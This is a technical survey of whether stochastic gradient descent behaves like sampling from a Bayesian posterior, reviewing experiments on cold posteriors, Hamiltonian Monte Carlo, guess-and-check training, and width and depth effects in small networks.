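For linear models, gradient descent from random weights gives exact samples from the posterior, without needing noise or a steady state. For example, a model might multiply each of two inputs by its own weight and add the results. If the only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and a target of 2, the weights fit it when they sum to 2. Gradient descent on the squared loss always changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. If they start at 0.5 and −0.3, they end at 1.4 and 0.6, and the difference is still 0.8.

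If both starting weights are drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero, their difference is independent of their sum. Learning that the sum must be 2 then gives no information about the difference, so the difference has the same distribution in the posterior as before training. Gradient descent also leaves this distribution unchanged.

The same reasoning applies to linear models with any number of weights. Training changes the weights only in directions that affect the outputs on the training examples, and leaves their random starting values unchanged in every other direction. The reasoning also applies to a network in which only the last layer is trained, because the output is linear in that layer's weights. The result holds only if the prior is the same as the distribution of starting weights and training continues until the fit is exact.

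It fails if training stops earlier or the posterior allows imperfect fits. Consider a single basin with two weights, *x* and *y*, measured from its lowest point, and a loss with curvatures 1 and 4:

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x^2 + 4y^2\right).$$

With a flat prior, the posterior at temperature 1 is proportional to e<sup>-L</sup>. Its standard deviation is 1 in the *x* direction and 1/2 in the *y* direction, a ratio of 2. Changing the temperature multiplies both standard deviations by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 2.

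Gradient descent with infinitely small steps, called gradient flow, shrinks each weight exponentially at a rate equal to its curvature:

$$x(t) = x_0\,e^{-t}, \qquad y(t) = y_0\,e^{-4t}.$$

If both weights start with a standard deviation of 1, after one unit of time the standard deviations are about 0.37 (e<sup>-1</sup>) and 0.018 (e<sup>-4</sup>). Their ratio is about 20 (e<sup>3</sup>), whereas the posterior's ratio is 2. The flow's ratio passes 2 after about 0.23 units of time and keeps growing. Adding equal noise in both directions would eventually bring the ratio back to 2. But if the variance of the noise were proportional to the curvature, the ratio would end at 1.

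These errors do not affect counts of functions if every setting in the basin computes the same function, because it then does not matter where in the basin SGD stops. But if settings with *x* above 0.5 compute a different function, that function has a posterior probability of about 31 per cent, and gradient flow finds it in about 9 per cent of runs.

### A posterior adjusted for accessibility

Real loss landscapes, unlike this basin, are flat in many directions. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, extended the noise argument to such landscapes with singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings are equivalent. Near a solution, the volume of weights with a loss less than ε above the minimum follows a power law:

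$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and a smaller λ means more volume remains at low loss. In the quadratic basin λ is 1, so making ε a hundred times smaller makes the volume a hundred times smaller. If one of the two directions were completely flat, λ would be 1/2 and the volume would shrink only tenfold.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which a particle moves easily through some parts and gets stuck in others. If the process reaches a steady state, the density of SGD's final weights is

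$$p_{s}(w) \propto e^{-L(w)/D},$$

where *L* is the average training loss and *D* measures how easily SGD moves through the region, which depends on λ. The likelihood of *m* training examples is e<sup>-mL</sup>, so SGD's density is the likelihood raised to the power 1/(*mD*). It is a tempered posterior whose temperature depends on how accessible each region is, and SGD concentrates more heavily than the posterior in some areas because it cannot easily reach others.

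They offer this to explain the agreement that Mingard and colleagues found, but the assumptions do not fit those experiments well. The derivation requires large batches, a small learning rate, long training and a steady state, while the main MNIST experiment used batches of 32 and stopped early. The derivation also assumes that *D* is nearly constant within the region it describes. Proportional sampling depends largely on how often SGD runs end in each region, and a result about one region cannot determine that.

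Their own measurements also make a steady state across the whole landscape seem unlikely. For ResNet-18, the distance the weights moved late in training grew roughly as time to the power 0.004, so training ten times as long would increase it by about 1 per cent. At that rate, the weights would hardly ever move between distant regions.

The direct test of the result used a toy data set called moons, in which the two classes form interlocking crescents. Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many copies of a small network with SGD and approximated the posterior with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds uniform noise to SGD's steps. They grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD's solutions fell in one cluster more often than the posterior samples did, but after correcting for accessibility the two distributions were almost identical. The correction includes a length scale, which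 they chose by comparing the fit at different values, so the match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. The theory also doesn't cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam. A related analysis, *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), describes how SGD with small steps moves along the set of weights with zero loss, but it doesn't cover networks with ReLU units, whose response has a sharp corner.

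### Corrupted labels and smaller training sets

According to the basin argument, the match between SGD and the posterior should weaken when differences in volume are smaller. Mingard and colleagues tested this by randomising 20 per cent of the MNIST training labels and comparing the trained networks with the Gaussian process on 50 test images, using squared loss. With the randomised labels, the posterior favoured accurate functions less strongly, as estimated by expectation propagation.

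| | Gaussian process posterior | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of probability on functions both methods found | 99.3% | 24.3% |
| Average test error | 5.80% | 13.4% |

Training found nearly all the functions with high posterior probability, but about three-quarters of the runs ended at other functions, which together have less than 1 per cent of the posterior probability. Training therefore reached those functions roughly a hundred times as often as proportional sampling predicts. The posterior draws were too concentrated on the functions found by both methods for chance to explain the gap. The average test error after training was also more than twice that of the posterior draws, so this time the departure from the posterior mattered even for how well networks generalise overall.

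Mingard and colleagues attribute the poor match to the weaker bias, as the basin argument predicts. This is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. The Gaussian process calculation requires outputs close to their targets, while training can stop once the predicted labels match the training labels. This difference may matter more when some training labels are wrong and hard to fit. A finite network may also memorise wrong labels differently from an infinitely wide one.

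Changing the amount of training data gave a result in the same direction. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 MNIST images, the most probable functions became more probable by several orders of magnitude, fewer functions accounted for 90 per cent of the probability, and SGD and the posterior matched much more closely. The basin argument predicts this, but any two methods would also agree more as extra data made both more accurate.

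### An approximation to gradient descent that fits less well

The neural tangent kernel, a mathematical model of gradient descent, predicted SGD's choices less well than random sampling did. Mingard and colleagues compared ten million samples from the kernel with a million SGD runs on MNIST. Every function in the kernel's samples also appeared in the SGD runs, but those functions accounted for only 65.8 per cent of the runs. The kernel put too much probability on a single function with two errors. In the main experiment, by contrast, the functions shared with the Gaussian process posterior accounted for 97.7 per cent of SGD runs.

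So the posterior, which involves no gradient descent, matched SGD more closely than this approximation to gradient descent did. The authors suspect that the kernel matched less well because its steps are infinitely small. If they are right, the size of SGD's steps affects which functions it finds, and an explanation of the match that assumes very small steps may not apply to ordinary training.

### Batch size, learning rate and optimiser

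The posterior does not depend on batch size or learning rate, so any effect these have on the results must come from the optimiser. Mingard and colleagues varied both while training their MNIST network with Adam and cross-entropy loss.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Standard | 1.13% |
| 128 | Standard | 2.20% |
| 512 | Standard | 2.67% |
| 512 | Four times standard | 2.14% |

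In the Langevin picture, the temperature depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, so multiplying both by four leaves it unchanged. As expected, a batch size of 128 at the standard learning rate and a batch size of 512 at four times that rate gave very similar results. The average error was almost the same at both settings, and so were the probabilities of the most common functions.

With squared loss, however, larger batches improved generalisation, because SGD then ended more often at a few accurate functions that were already highly probable. Since less noise helped with one loss and hurt with the other, temperature alone cannot explain the results. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the form of the loss and perhaps correlations in the noise also matter.

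The choice of optimiser interacts with these settings. Adam and Adagrad gave similar distributions over functions. RMSprop and Adadelta also gave similar distributions to each other, but these differed noticeably from those of the first pair. Adam with batches of 32 behaved much like RMSprop with batches of 128. All these distributions still correlated with the posterior, so on clean MNIST labels, changing the optimiser mostly shifted probability among functions the posterior already favoured.

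### Cold posteriors

The comparisons with a Gaussian process leave open whether the posterior of a finite network behaves in the same way. Researchers can approximate that posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves the weights around by random steps designed to visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, used a version that calculates gradients from batches. They sampled from posteriors at different temperatures:

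$$p_T(\theta|S) \propto \big[P(S|\theta)\,p(\theta)\big]^{1/T}.$$

At *T* = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. If one setting of the weights has twice the density of another at *T* = 1, it has 1,024 times the other's density at *T* = 0.1. Lowering the temperature has the same effect as repeating the training data several times and sharpening the prior to match.

Wenzel and colleagues tested a 20-layer image classifier, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier on film reviews. In each case they averaged the predictions of several networks sampled from the posterior. With the ordinary posterior (*T* = 1), the average predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD. "Cold" posteriors, with *T* below 1, did much better. On CIFAR-10, even *T* = 0.0001 beat both the ordinary posterior and the single SGD network, and on the reviews the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

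They looked for faults in the sampler and found none large enough to explain the effect. On small networks with artificial data, their method agreed closely with a slower, more exact one. Changing the batch size or the variance of the prior did not remove the effect. But they found that their prior was poor, since a typical ResNet-20 with weights drawn from it put nearly all CIFAR-10 images into the same few classes.

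A poor result at *T* = 1 does not count directly against the claim that networks generalise because of their posterior. Wenzel and colleagues tested a different posterior from the one Mingard and colleagues define. They used the usual cross-entropy likelihood, under which networks with some training errors can still have a substantial share of the posterior. Mingard and colleagues' posterior excludes any network with training errors, and they compare their likelihood to a low-temperature version of cross-entropy. Good results at very low temperatures do not confirm their view either, because as *T* approaches 0, the cold posterior concentrates on the weights with the highest density and volume no longer matters.

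### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which uses the whole training set at every step. HMC treats the current weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, and calculates its path over a surface that is lowest where the posterior density is highest. It then accepts or rejects the end point using a rule that corrects for errors in that calculation. In theory, HMC samples the posterior exactly if it runs for long enough.

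The HMC experiment ran on 512 of Google's specialised AI chips. It used a version of ResNet-20 with smooth activation functions and 40,960 CIFAR-10 training images. Each sample took 70,248 steps. There were three separate chains. The first 50 samples of each were discarded and the next 240 kept, which gave 720 networks. The whole run took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. The table compares the average prediction of the 240 networks in a chain, at *T* = 1, with a single SGD network and with the average of 50 SGD networks, known as a deep ensemble. Each figure is a mean over three runs, which for HMC are the three chains.

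| | One HMC chain (240 networks, averaged) | One SGD network | 50 SGD networks, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary test images | 89.64% | 83.44% | 88.49% |
| Accuracy on corrupted test images | 70.91% | 71.04% | 76.99% |
| Agreement with HMC, ordinary images | 94.01% | 85.48% | 91.52% |
| Agreement with HMC, corrupted images | 86.00% | 72.01% | 79.29% |

Agreement is the share of images on which two methods predict the same class. HMC's own figures compare one chain with the other two combined. The corrupted images have noise, blur or similar damage that was absent from the training set.

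The posterior at *T* = 1 did well on ordinary test images. Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, which randomly shifts and flips training images. When they ran the code of Wenzel and colleagues with augmentation, lowering *T* from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 85.47 to 89.63 per cent. Without augmentation, the same change reduced accuracy from 84.27 to 80.84 per cent. Augmentation in effect supplies extra data, which could justify a lower temperature.

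Later work found that augmentation is not the only cause. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of three factors alone: augmentation, the prior, and curation (selecting examples with clear labels). *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect appears only when the posterior underfits, meaning that its networks fit the training data less well than they could.

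The deep ensemble gives some evidence that SGD resembles posterior sampling. If SGD drew networks from the posterior, the average of 50 SGD networks should make similar predictions to the HMC average. On ordinary images, the ensemble agreed with HMC on 91.52 per cent of predictions, almost the same as SGLD, which aims to sample the posterior and agreed on 91.54 per cent. The resemblance was weaker on corrupted images, where the ensemble was about six percentage points more accurate than HMC and agreed with it much less often.

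### Did the sampler cover the posterior?

One objection to the HMC results is that the chains may have missed much of the posterior. The posterior is a distribution over weights, so a correct sampler must spend time in each region of weight space in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Several chains could produce equally varied predictions and still all spend too much time in small regions and too little in large ones. If the large regions contain the simpler functions, the samples would generalise worse than the true posterior.

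Izmailov and colleagues checked their chains with a statistic called R-hat, which is close to 1 when the pooled chains vary little more than each chain does alone. R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but it was very large for some individual weights, so the chains were sampling different parts of weight space.

A chain can sample functions correctly even if it covers the weights poorly. For example, it can miss copies of a network that differ only in the order of their hidden units, because those copies all compute the same function. Izmailov and colleagues care mainly about predictions, and they found no evidence of a problem there. But they acknowledge that no test can prove convergence, because a region the chains never visited could contain most of the posterior.

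In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) re-examined the published samples and counted how often all three chains predicted the same class. The chains agreed on 90 per cent of ordinary test images but on less than 60 per cent of images with some kinds of corruption. To see how much disagreement the limited number of samples could cause, they made artificial chains by resampling the first one, and these agreed at least 94 per cent of the time. Each real chain had therefore explored only part of the posterior's range of predictions.

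This makes the objection convincing for corrupted images, which is also where HMC did worst. But even a perfect sampler could do worse than SGD. Bayesian prediction is the best possible on average if the data come from the assumed prior, as they did in the artificial experiments of Wenzel and colleagues. Photographs do not come from a network with random weights, so SGD could have an additional bias that helps.

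### Single networks and averages

The HMC accuracy of 89.64 per cent comes from averaging the predictions of the 240 networks in a chain, which can greatly improve accuracy. For example, if three classifiers in a two-class task are each right two-thirds of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right about 74 per cent of the time. HMC's advantage over a single SGD network therefore does not show that a typical network from the posterior is better than one trained with SGD.

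Izmailov and colleagues report the opposite for individual networks. They say that HMC samples networks with a considerably worse training loss than SGD reaches, and that each sample is inferior to an SGD solution. They tested a small fully connected network on MNIST images with increasing random noise. At one noise level, SGD classified nearly 60 per cent of the images correctly and a single HMC sample only about 20 per cent. Lowering HMC's temperature to 0.001 closed the gap, which suggests that much of the difference came from how closely the networks fitted the training data.

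This evidence counts against the idea that SGD samples individual networks from the ordinary posterior at *T* = 1. It is much weaker evidence on whether a typical random network generalises as well as a trained one when both fit the training data perfectly, because HMC at *T* = 1 does not require a perfect fit. Testing that claim requires individual random networks with no training errors, and guessing weights at random can find these only when the training set is very small.

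## Guessing weights until they fit the data

Guess and check can supply the networks this test needs. Each network it accepts is an exact draw from the posterior of the same finite network that SGD trains, so the comparison doesn't need an infinite-width approximation or a Markov chain that might miss a region of parameter space. The experimenter only has to compare the average test accuracy of the accepted networks with that of networks trained by SGD on the same examples. However, the method takes so much computation that most such experiments have been limited to a few dozen training images.

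### What another example costs

Tossing a coin for each label would get all *n* two-class labels right with probability 2<sup>-n</sup>. That is one chance in 65,536 for 16 labels and about one in 4.3 billion for 32. With ten classes, guessing becomes impractical even sooner, since random labelling gets 30 labels right with probability 10<sup>-30</sup>.

A random network can fit the training data less often than coin flips would. Peleg and Hein note that random networks may tend to give every image the same label, which never fits a training set containing both classes. Suppose the training set has one image from each class, and a random network gives both the same label in 90 per cent of draws. In the other 10 per cent, it gets both right half the time, so it fits the set in 5 per cent of all draws. Coin flips would fit it 25 per cent of the time.

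With more examples, random networks can do far better than the coin, to the extent that they generalise. Let *S<sub>n</sub>* be the first *n* training examples. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$\frac{P(S_{n+1})}{P(S_n)} = \Pr\big[\text{a random network that fits } S_n \text{ also gets example } n+1 \text{ right}\big].$$

Averaged over possible new examples, the right-hand side is the test accuracy of guess and check, so each extra example multiplies the number of guesses by roughly one divided by that accuracy. If guessed networks did no better than a coin flip on new images, this factor would be 2, and going from 16 images to 32 would take 65,536 times as many guesses. If they classify 83 per cent of new images correctly, the factor is about 1.2, and the same increase takes about 20 times as many. The number of guesses still grows exponentially while the accuracy stays below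 100 per cent, and it grows fastest on hard tasks.

### The experiment that named the volume hypothesis

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) named the volume hypothesis and tested it with guess and check. Slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, describe the set-up. The researchers used a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights. They tested it on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with between 2 and 32 training images and 10,000 test images. For each guess, they drew every weight uniformly from −1 to 1. A LeNet of this size can fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images.

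The guessed networks did much better than linear models, and their test accuracy was comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. Wider networks did better than narrow ones. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the bias which makes networks generalise is "generic", meaning it does not depend strongly on the optimiser.

This comparison depends on how the loss is calculated. Cross-entropy loss depends on how confident a network is as well as whether its labels are correct. In a ReLU network, if you ignore threshold terms, doubling all the weights in one layer doubles the outputs. This makes the network more confident without changing any labels, so the loss on a correctly labelled image falls, and scaling up further can push it as close to zero as you like. The researchers therefore normalised each layer's weights before calculating the loss, then sorted the networks into bins by normalised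 loss and compared SGD with guessing inside each bin.

Chiang and colleagues write in their slides that without the bins, SGD "would perform much much better", because most of the networks that guessing finds have high normalised losses. They also found that networks with lower losses did better on the test images, even though every network in the comparison had perfect training accuracy.

Comparing networks within loss bins is a reasonable way to test whether SGD does anything useful besides lowering the loss. But the volume hypothesis is about typical networks that fit the data, and a typical guessed network has a high loss. If SGD reliably finds the rare low-loss networks, and those generalise better, then SGD contributes to generalisation in a way that comparisons within bins cannot show. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that lowering the loss is all SGD is meant to do, so it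 should not count as a mysterious bias. That seems fair, but volume then explains only how well networks generalise at a given loss, which is much less than the original claim.

Guessing took too much compute with larger training sets or more classes, so for those cases Chiang and colleagues tried two other optimisers that use no gradients. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search tries random points near the best weights found so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD, which is evidence that gradients are not essential to generalisation. But each method makes a series of local improvements and might have a bias of its own, so neither result is strong evidence about volume. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments do not directly support the hypothesis.

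### Starting weights that stop SGD early

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and found that the earlier version had put SGD at a disadvantage. They used 16 MNIST images, eight 0s and eight 7s, and collected 2,000 LeNets that fit them from each method. SGD ran for 60 epochs with batches of two images. They tested the networks on all 2,008 MNIST test images of those digits.

With weights drawn from −1 to 1, as in the original experiment, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy and guessing 82.8 per cent. Peleg and Hein then switched to Kaiming initialisation, the usual choice for ReLU networks, which makes the random weights smaller when a unit has more inputs. SGD's average accuracy rose to 96.3 per cent, while the accuracy of guessing hardly changed. With this initialisation, SGD misclassified about 74 of the 2,008 images on average, and guessing about 345.

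Guessing is indifferent to the scale of the weights for the same reason that confidence is easy to fake. Multiplying a whole layer by a positive number changes the size of the outputs but not which class has the larger one, so a guess fits at one scale if it fits at another. For SGD the scale matters a great deal, because it affects how fast the weights move. Let *m* be the amount by which the output for the correct class exceeds the output for the wrong one. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e<sup>-m</sup>), and the size of its slope is

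$$\left|\frac{d\,\text{loss}}{dm}\right| = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

Suppose a five-layer LeNet with weights between −0.2 and 0.2 barely classifies an image correctly, with *m* = 0.01. The slope is about 0.5, so SGD keeps adjusting the weights. If every weight is made five times as large, the range becomes −1 to 1 and, again ignoring threshold terms, *m* grows by a factor of 5<sup>5</sup> = 3,125, to about 31. The slope drops to about 3 × 10<sup>-14</sup>, and SGD effectively stops, although the image is just as close to being misclassified as before. Peleg and Hein measured the gradients during training and found that, with weights from −1 to 1, SGD nearly stopped once the network classified the training images correctly. Chiang and colleagues had therefore in effect compared random networks with half-trained ones.

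Peleg and Hein tested whether SGD's advantage comes only from reaching a lower loss. They stopped well-initialised SGD after a single epoch, when its normalised losses covered about the same range as those of the guessed networks. SGD still had higher test accuracy, both on average and within each loss bin. This counts against the defence that volume explains generalisation at a given loss, although it is one small experiment on an easy pair of digits.

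In a more direct test, SGD started from 500 guessed networks that already fitted all 16 images. If volume alone decided which function training found, further training should not have improved these networks on average. But SGD kept changing them, and most generalised better afterwards, with average test accuracy rising from 82.5 to 95 per cent. The results were much like those of SGD from ordinary random weights.

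This counts against the idea that SGD stops at the first fitting function it reaches. Mingard and colleagues found about the same match with the posterior when they trained past that point, but they used 10,000 training images. With that many images, fitting networks may differ so little that further training hardly helps, whereas it clearly helps with 16.

Typical networks that fit the training data do not generalise as well as trained ones on this task, so claim (b) fails. The exact form of claim (a), that SGD matches the posterior function by function, also fails. A match to within a factor of ten is still arithmetically possible, because the average errors differ by a factor of less than five.

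### Width and the choice of yardstick

Chiang and colleagues took the effect of width as evidence that widening a network increases the relative volume of good solutions. Peleg and Hein traced the effect to how the original experiment normalised the loss. It divided a network's output by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms. A matrix's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The product of these norms is a poor measure of how sharply the network responds to its input. For example, an identity matrix of any size leaves its input unchanged, but its Frobenius norm is 2 if it is 4 × 4 and 4 if it is 16 × 16. Such differences multiply over several layers, so a wide network may get a much worse normalised loss than a narrow one that behaves the same way.

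Peleg and Hein instead divide by an estimate of how fast the output can change as the image changes. Let *g*(*x*) be the output for one class minus the output for the other on image *x*. Their normalised output is

$$\tilde\rho(x) = \frac{g(x)}{\max_z \lVert \nabla g(z) \rVert},$$

where the maximum runs over all the training and test images. The idea is that if *g*(*x*) is 6 and *g* never changes by more than 2 per unit of distance, you would have to alter the image by at least 3 units to change its label. This distance is the margin. Since the maximum covers only the images in the data set, and *g* could change faster elsewhere, the formula estimates the margin without guaranteeing it.

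An invented example shows how the choice of measure can make width appear to matter. Suppose that, at each of two widths, half the guessed networks have a margin of 1 and an accuracy of 80 per cent, and the other half have a margin of 2 and an accuracy of 86 per cent. Suppose also that the weight norms make the normalised outputs of the wide networks half as large as those of the narrow ones.

| Guessed networks | Accuracy | Margin | Normalised output, narrow | Normalised output, wide |
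|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 80% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Other half | 86% | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Average accuracy is 83 per cent at both widths, but in the bin for a normalised output of 1, the narrow networks have an accuracy of 80 per cent and the wide ones 86, so width appears to help. Comparing networks with the same margin can mislead in the opposite direction, making width appear harmful. If widening doubled every margin without changing any accuracy, the bin for a margin of 2 would contain narrow networks with 86 per cent accuracy and wide ones with 80.

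Peleg and Hein found that, for the same guessed networks, accuracy in a fixed bin rose with width under the original normalisation and fell with width under theirs. Some bins were empty at some widths. They think their normalisation is more accurate, but they sensibly base their main conclusions on the average over all networks that fit the data, which requires no normalisation.

By that average, the accuracy of guessing stayed about the same as the networks got wider, apart from a slight improvement among the narrower LeNets on CIFAR-10, while SGD improved clearly. The experiments tested LeNets with between 269 and 43,746 weights on MNIST, as well as multilayer perceptrons and small ResNets, and were repeated on CIFAR-10. Each point on the curves averages four training sets, and for each set, each method supplied 100 networks that fit it.

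The chance that a random network fits the training set also stayed about the same at every width. This largely follows from the first finding. By the identity given earlier, the chance of fitting *n* examples is a product of accuracies, one for each example added. If guessing has the same accuracy at every width for every training set size, its chance of a fit must be about the same too.

The guarantees of Buzaglo and colleagues and of Madhow and Wang weaken as the student network gets wider. In these experiments, however, the curves were flat, and random networks that fit the data did not get worse even when the number of weights rose by a factor of more than 160. On tasks like these, the bounds probably grow with width much more than they need to.

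The margin grew strongly with width in networks trained with SGD, but only slightly in guessed ones. Chiang and colleagues had already wondered whether volume favours fragile solutions. In their slides, they compare two decision boundaries, one with over 10,000 times the volume of the other, and ask whether networks' architecture makes them vulnerable to small, deliberate changes in an image. If large margins are rare among random fitting networks, as the later results suggest, something in gradient descent must be biased towards them.

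When Peleg and Hein trained their narrowest network on 400 images, it fitted them all and generalised well, so good weights do exist for narrow networks. Those weights would also have fitted a much smaller training set, but SGD did not find weights as good when trained on only the smaller set. Peleg and Hein ask whether an optimiser with a different bias could find such weights. If so, the benefit of large networks might partly be an artefact of how people train them.

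### Depth

Adding layers had a different effect. Peleg and Hein started from a LeNet with two convolutional and three fully connected layers and removed the largest layer at each step until one of each kind remained. Guessed networks always did worse as depth increased. Trained networks also did worse on harder tasks, such as telling 3 from 5 or birds from ships, but their performance stayed about level on telling 0 from 7. Because performance fell under both methods, Peleg and Hein attribute the decline to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general. They expect that deeper networks would also do well under guessing with enough data, but they did not have the resources to check.

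Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the training images by chance. Peleg and Hein take this as a sign that deeper networks produce more complex functions. But Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that, in very wide networks, depth can also strengthen the preference for constant answers. A constant function can never fit a balanced training set, so deep networks might instead fail to fit because their typical function is too simple. The success rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but one could do so by measuring the complexity of the random functions before selecting those that fit the data.

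### Theorems about guessing in matrix factorisation

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusions for a simpler model, matrix factorisation. This model multiplies several weight matrices together, with or without a nonlinear step in between. The product has to match a target matrix, but the training data give only partial information about the target, such as some of its entries. They proved that guess and check gets worse as the matrices get wider, until it does no better than chance, but gets better as the number of matrices grows, until it recovers the target almost perfectly. Both theorems need assumptions about the weights and the data.

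A 2 × 2 target shows why this might happen. Suppose the top row is 2 and 4, the bottom left entry is 3, and the bottom right entry is missing. If the two rows are proportional, which makes the matrix rank one, the missing entry must be 6. Now let the model multiply a 2 × *k* matrix *U* by a *k* × 2 matrix *V*, with independent random entries centred on zero. Each entry of the product is

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \sum_{r=1}^{k} U_{ir} V_{rj}.$$

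When the width *k* is 1, the rows are always proportional, so any guess that fits the three known entries also gets the missing one right. When *k* is very large, each entry is a sum of many small contributions, and the four entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve. The three known entries carry no information about the fourth, so guess and check accepts matrices whose fourth entry is a random number centred on zero. Gradient descent started from small weights can avoid this because it tends to build up low-rank matrices.

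Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying by a random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and these differences compound with each layer. If each layer increased the ratio between the largest and second-largest stretch by a factor of 1.5, twenty layers would increase it by a factor of about 3,300. The product is then almost rank one, so a deep random product that fits the three known entries will usually have a fourth entry close to 6. This bias leads to errors when the target is not close to rank one. If the known entries were 1, 0 and 0, from the identity matrix, the missing entry in a deep product would usually be near 0, but the correct value is 1.

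### Why the results can all be true

Guessing gets worse with width in matrix factorisation but not in image classifiers, and depth has opposite effects in the two settings. The theorems describe the limit as width or depth grows without bound, whereas the LeNets had two to five layers. More importantly, width and depth change the prior, and whether that helps depends on the target.

Very wide networks also approach a Gaussian process, but their outputs for two similar images remain strongly correlated, so the label on one picture of a 7 still helps predict the labels on others. Different entries in the 2 × 2 example have no such similarity, and their correlation is zero in the limit, so the prior loses everything useful there but keeps much of its value for images. This might also explain why extra width made so little difference to LeNets with guessed weights, since widening a network that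 is already close to its limit changes little. The explanation is incomplete, though, because the narrowest LeNets had only one or two channels per convolutional layer and can hardly have been close to an infinite-width limit.

Depth seems to strengthen a preference for a particular kind of simple function in each setting. For products of matrices, the preference is for matrices close to rank one, which is ideal if the target is also close to rank one. For ReLU networks, it is for functions that give most images the same answer, which doesn't suit a task where half the images belong to each class. This explanation of the LeNet results is a conjecture, but it fits the theorem about constant functions and the low success rates of guessing weights for deep networks.

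So neither pattern is a general law about neural networks, and the theorems neither support Peleg and Hein's result on width nor refute their result on depth. The two studies do agree that gradient descent can find good solutions where typical random ones are poor.

### How much can 32 examples show?

These results refute the strongest form of the hypothesis. If good solutions always made up most of the volume of parameter space that fits the training data, guessing would match properly trained SGD on 16 images of two easily distinguished digits, but guessing does much worse. Peleg and Hein found the same trends for other pairs of classes and for 4 and 32 training images.

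How much of the improvement over chance we attribute to the architecture depends on whether we measure accuracy or error rate. Random labelling would score 50 per cent, guessing weights scores about 83 per cent, and SGD scores about 96 per cent. Guessing therefore achieves most of the gain in percentage points, but it divides the error rate by only about three, while going from guessing to SGD divides it by nearly five. Some of the gain from guessing also reflects how easy it is to tell a 0 from a 7, which would help almost any sensible method.

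The main weakness is the sample size, because fitting 16 images eliminates few bad networks. A network with a 20 per cent error rate gets 16 random images right about 2.8 per cent of the time, while one with a 4 per cent error rate does so about 52 per cent of the time. The better network is therefore only about 18 times as likely to fit the data. If random weights produce networks of the worse kind more than 18 times as often, most of the networks that fit will be of that kind. With 600 images the factor is about 3 × 10<sup>47</sup>, which hardly any prior preference could outweigh. A test with 16 images is thus close to a test of the prior alone, whereas the original puzzle concerns networks trained on tens of thousands of images.

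Peleg and Hein partly answered this by extending the width and depth experiments to 128 training images for the digits 0 and 7, where they found the same trends. Their ability to guess weights that fit so many images is evidence of a strong architectural bias, since coin flips would get all 128 labels right about once in 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> attempts. But 0 and 7 are about the easiest pair of digits to tell apart, and the trends do not show that SGD's lead over guessing stayed as large.

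Defenders of the volume hypothesis can therefore accept the result for small samples and maintain that volume becomes more important than the optimiser as the data grow. This means giving up the claim that the optimiser is always secondary. The remaining claim predicts that SGD's advantage will shrink with more data, though it would gain only weak support if the advantage shrank just because both methods were approaching perfect accuracy. Guess and check needs too much computation to test this prediction, but Pakman and colleagues used a different sampling method and found that SGD's advantage generally shrinks between 30 and 600 training images.

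## Counting fitting networks as the training set grows

Guess and check is too slow to show whether typical fitting networks catch up with trained ones on larger training sets. Physicists face a similar problem when they count the arrangements of a material that have very low energy, and machine-learning researchers have borrowed one of their methods to count fitting networks.

### The density of states

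In physics, the density of states is the number of arrangements that have a given energy. Pakman and colleagues classify networks by two quantities instead, the training accuracy *A* and the test accuracy *Q*, and write *g*(*A*, *Q*) for the number of weight settings with that combination. If each of *N* weights is either −1 or 1, there are 2<sup>N</sup> settings in total, so

$$\sum_{A,Q} g(A,Q) = 2^N .$$

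With continuous weights, *g* is a volume instead of a count. Its logarithm is the Boltzmann entropy, so papers in this area call a kind of network "high-entropy" if it fills a lot of parameter space.

Among the networks that fit the training data perfectly, the share with test accuracy *Q* is

$$\frac{g(A_{\max}, Q)}{\sum_{Q'} g(A_{\max}, Q')} .$$

Guess and check would produce test accuracies in these proportions if anyone could run it for long enough. The distribution peaks at the accuracy of a typical fitting network, which the volume hypothesis predicts will be high.

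### How the Wang-Landau method finds rare networks

Even a tiny network has too many settings to list. *Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a perceptron with 100 binary weights, which has about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> settings. Checking them all at one per nanosecond would take more than 10<sup>13</sup> years. Random sampling doesn't solve the problem, because almost all the sampled networks will have the most common levels of accuracy.

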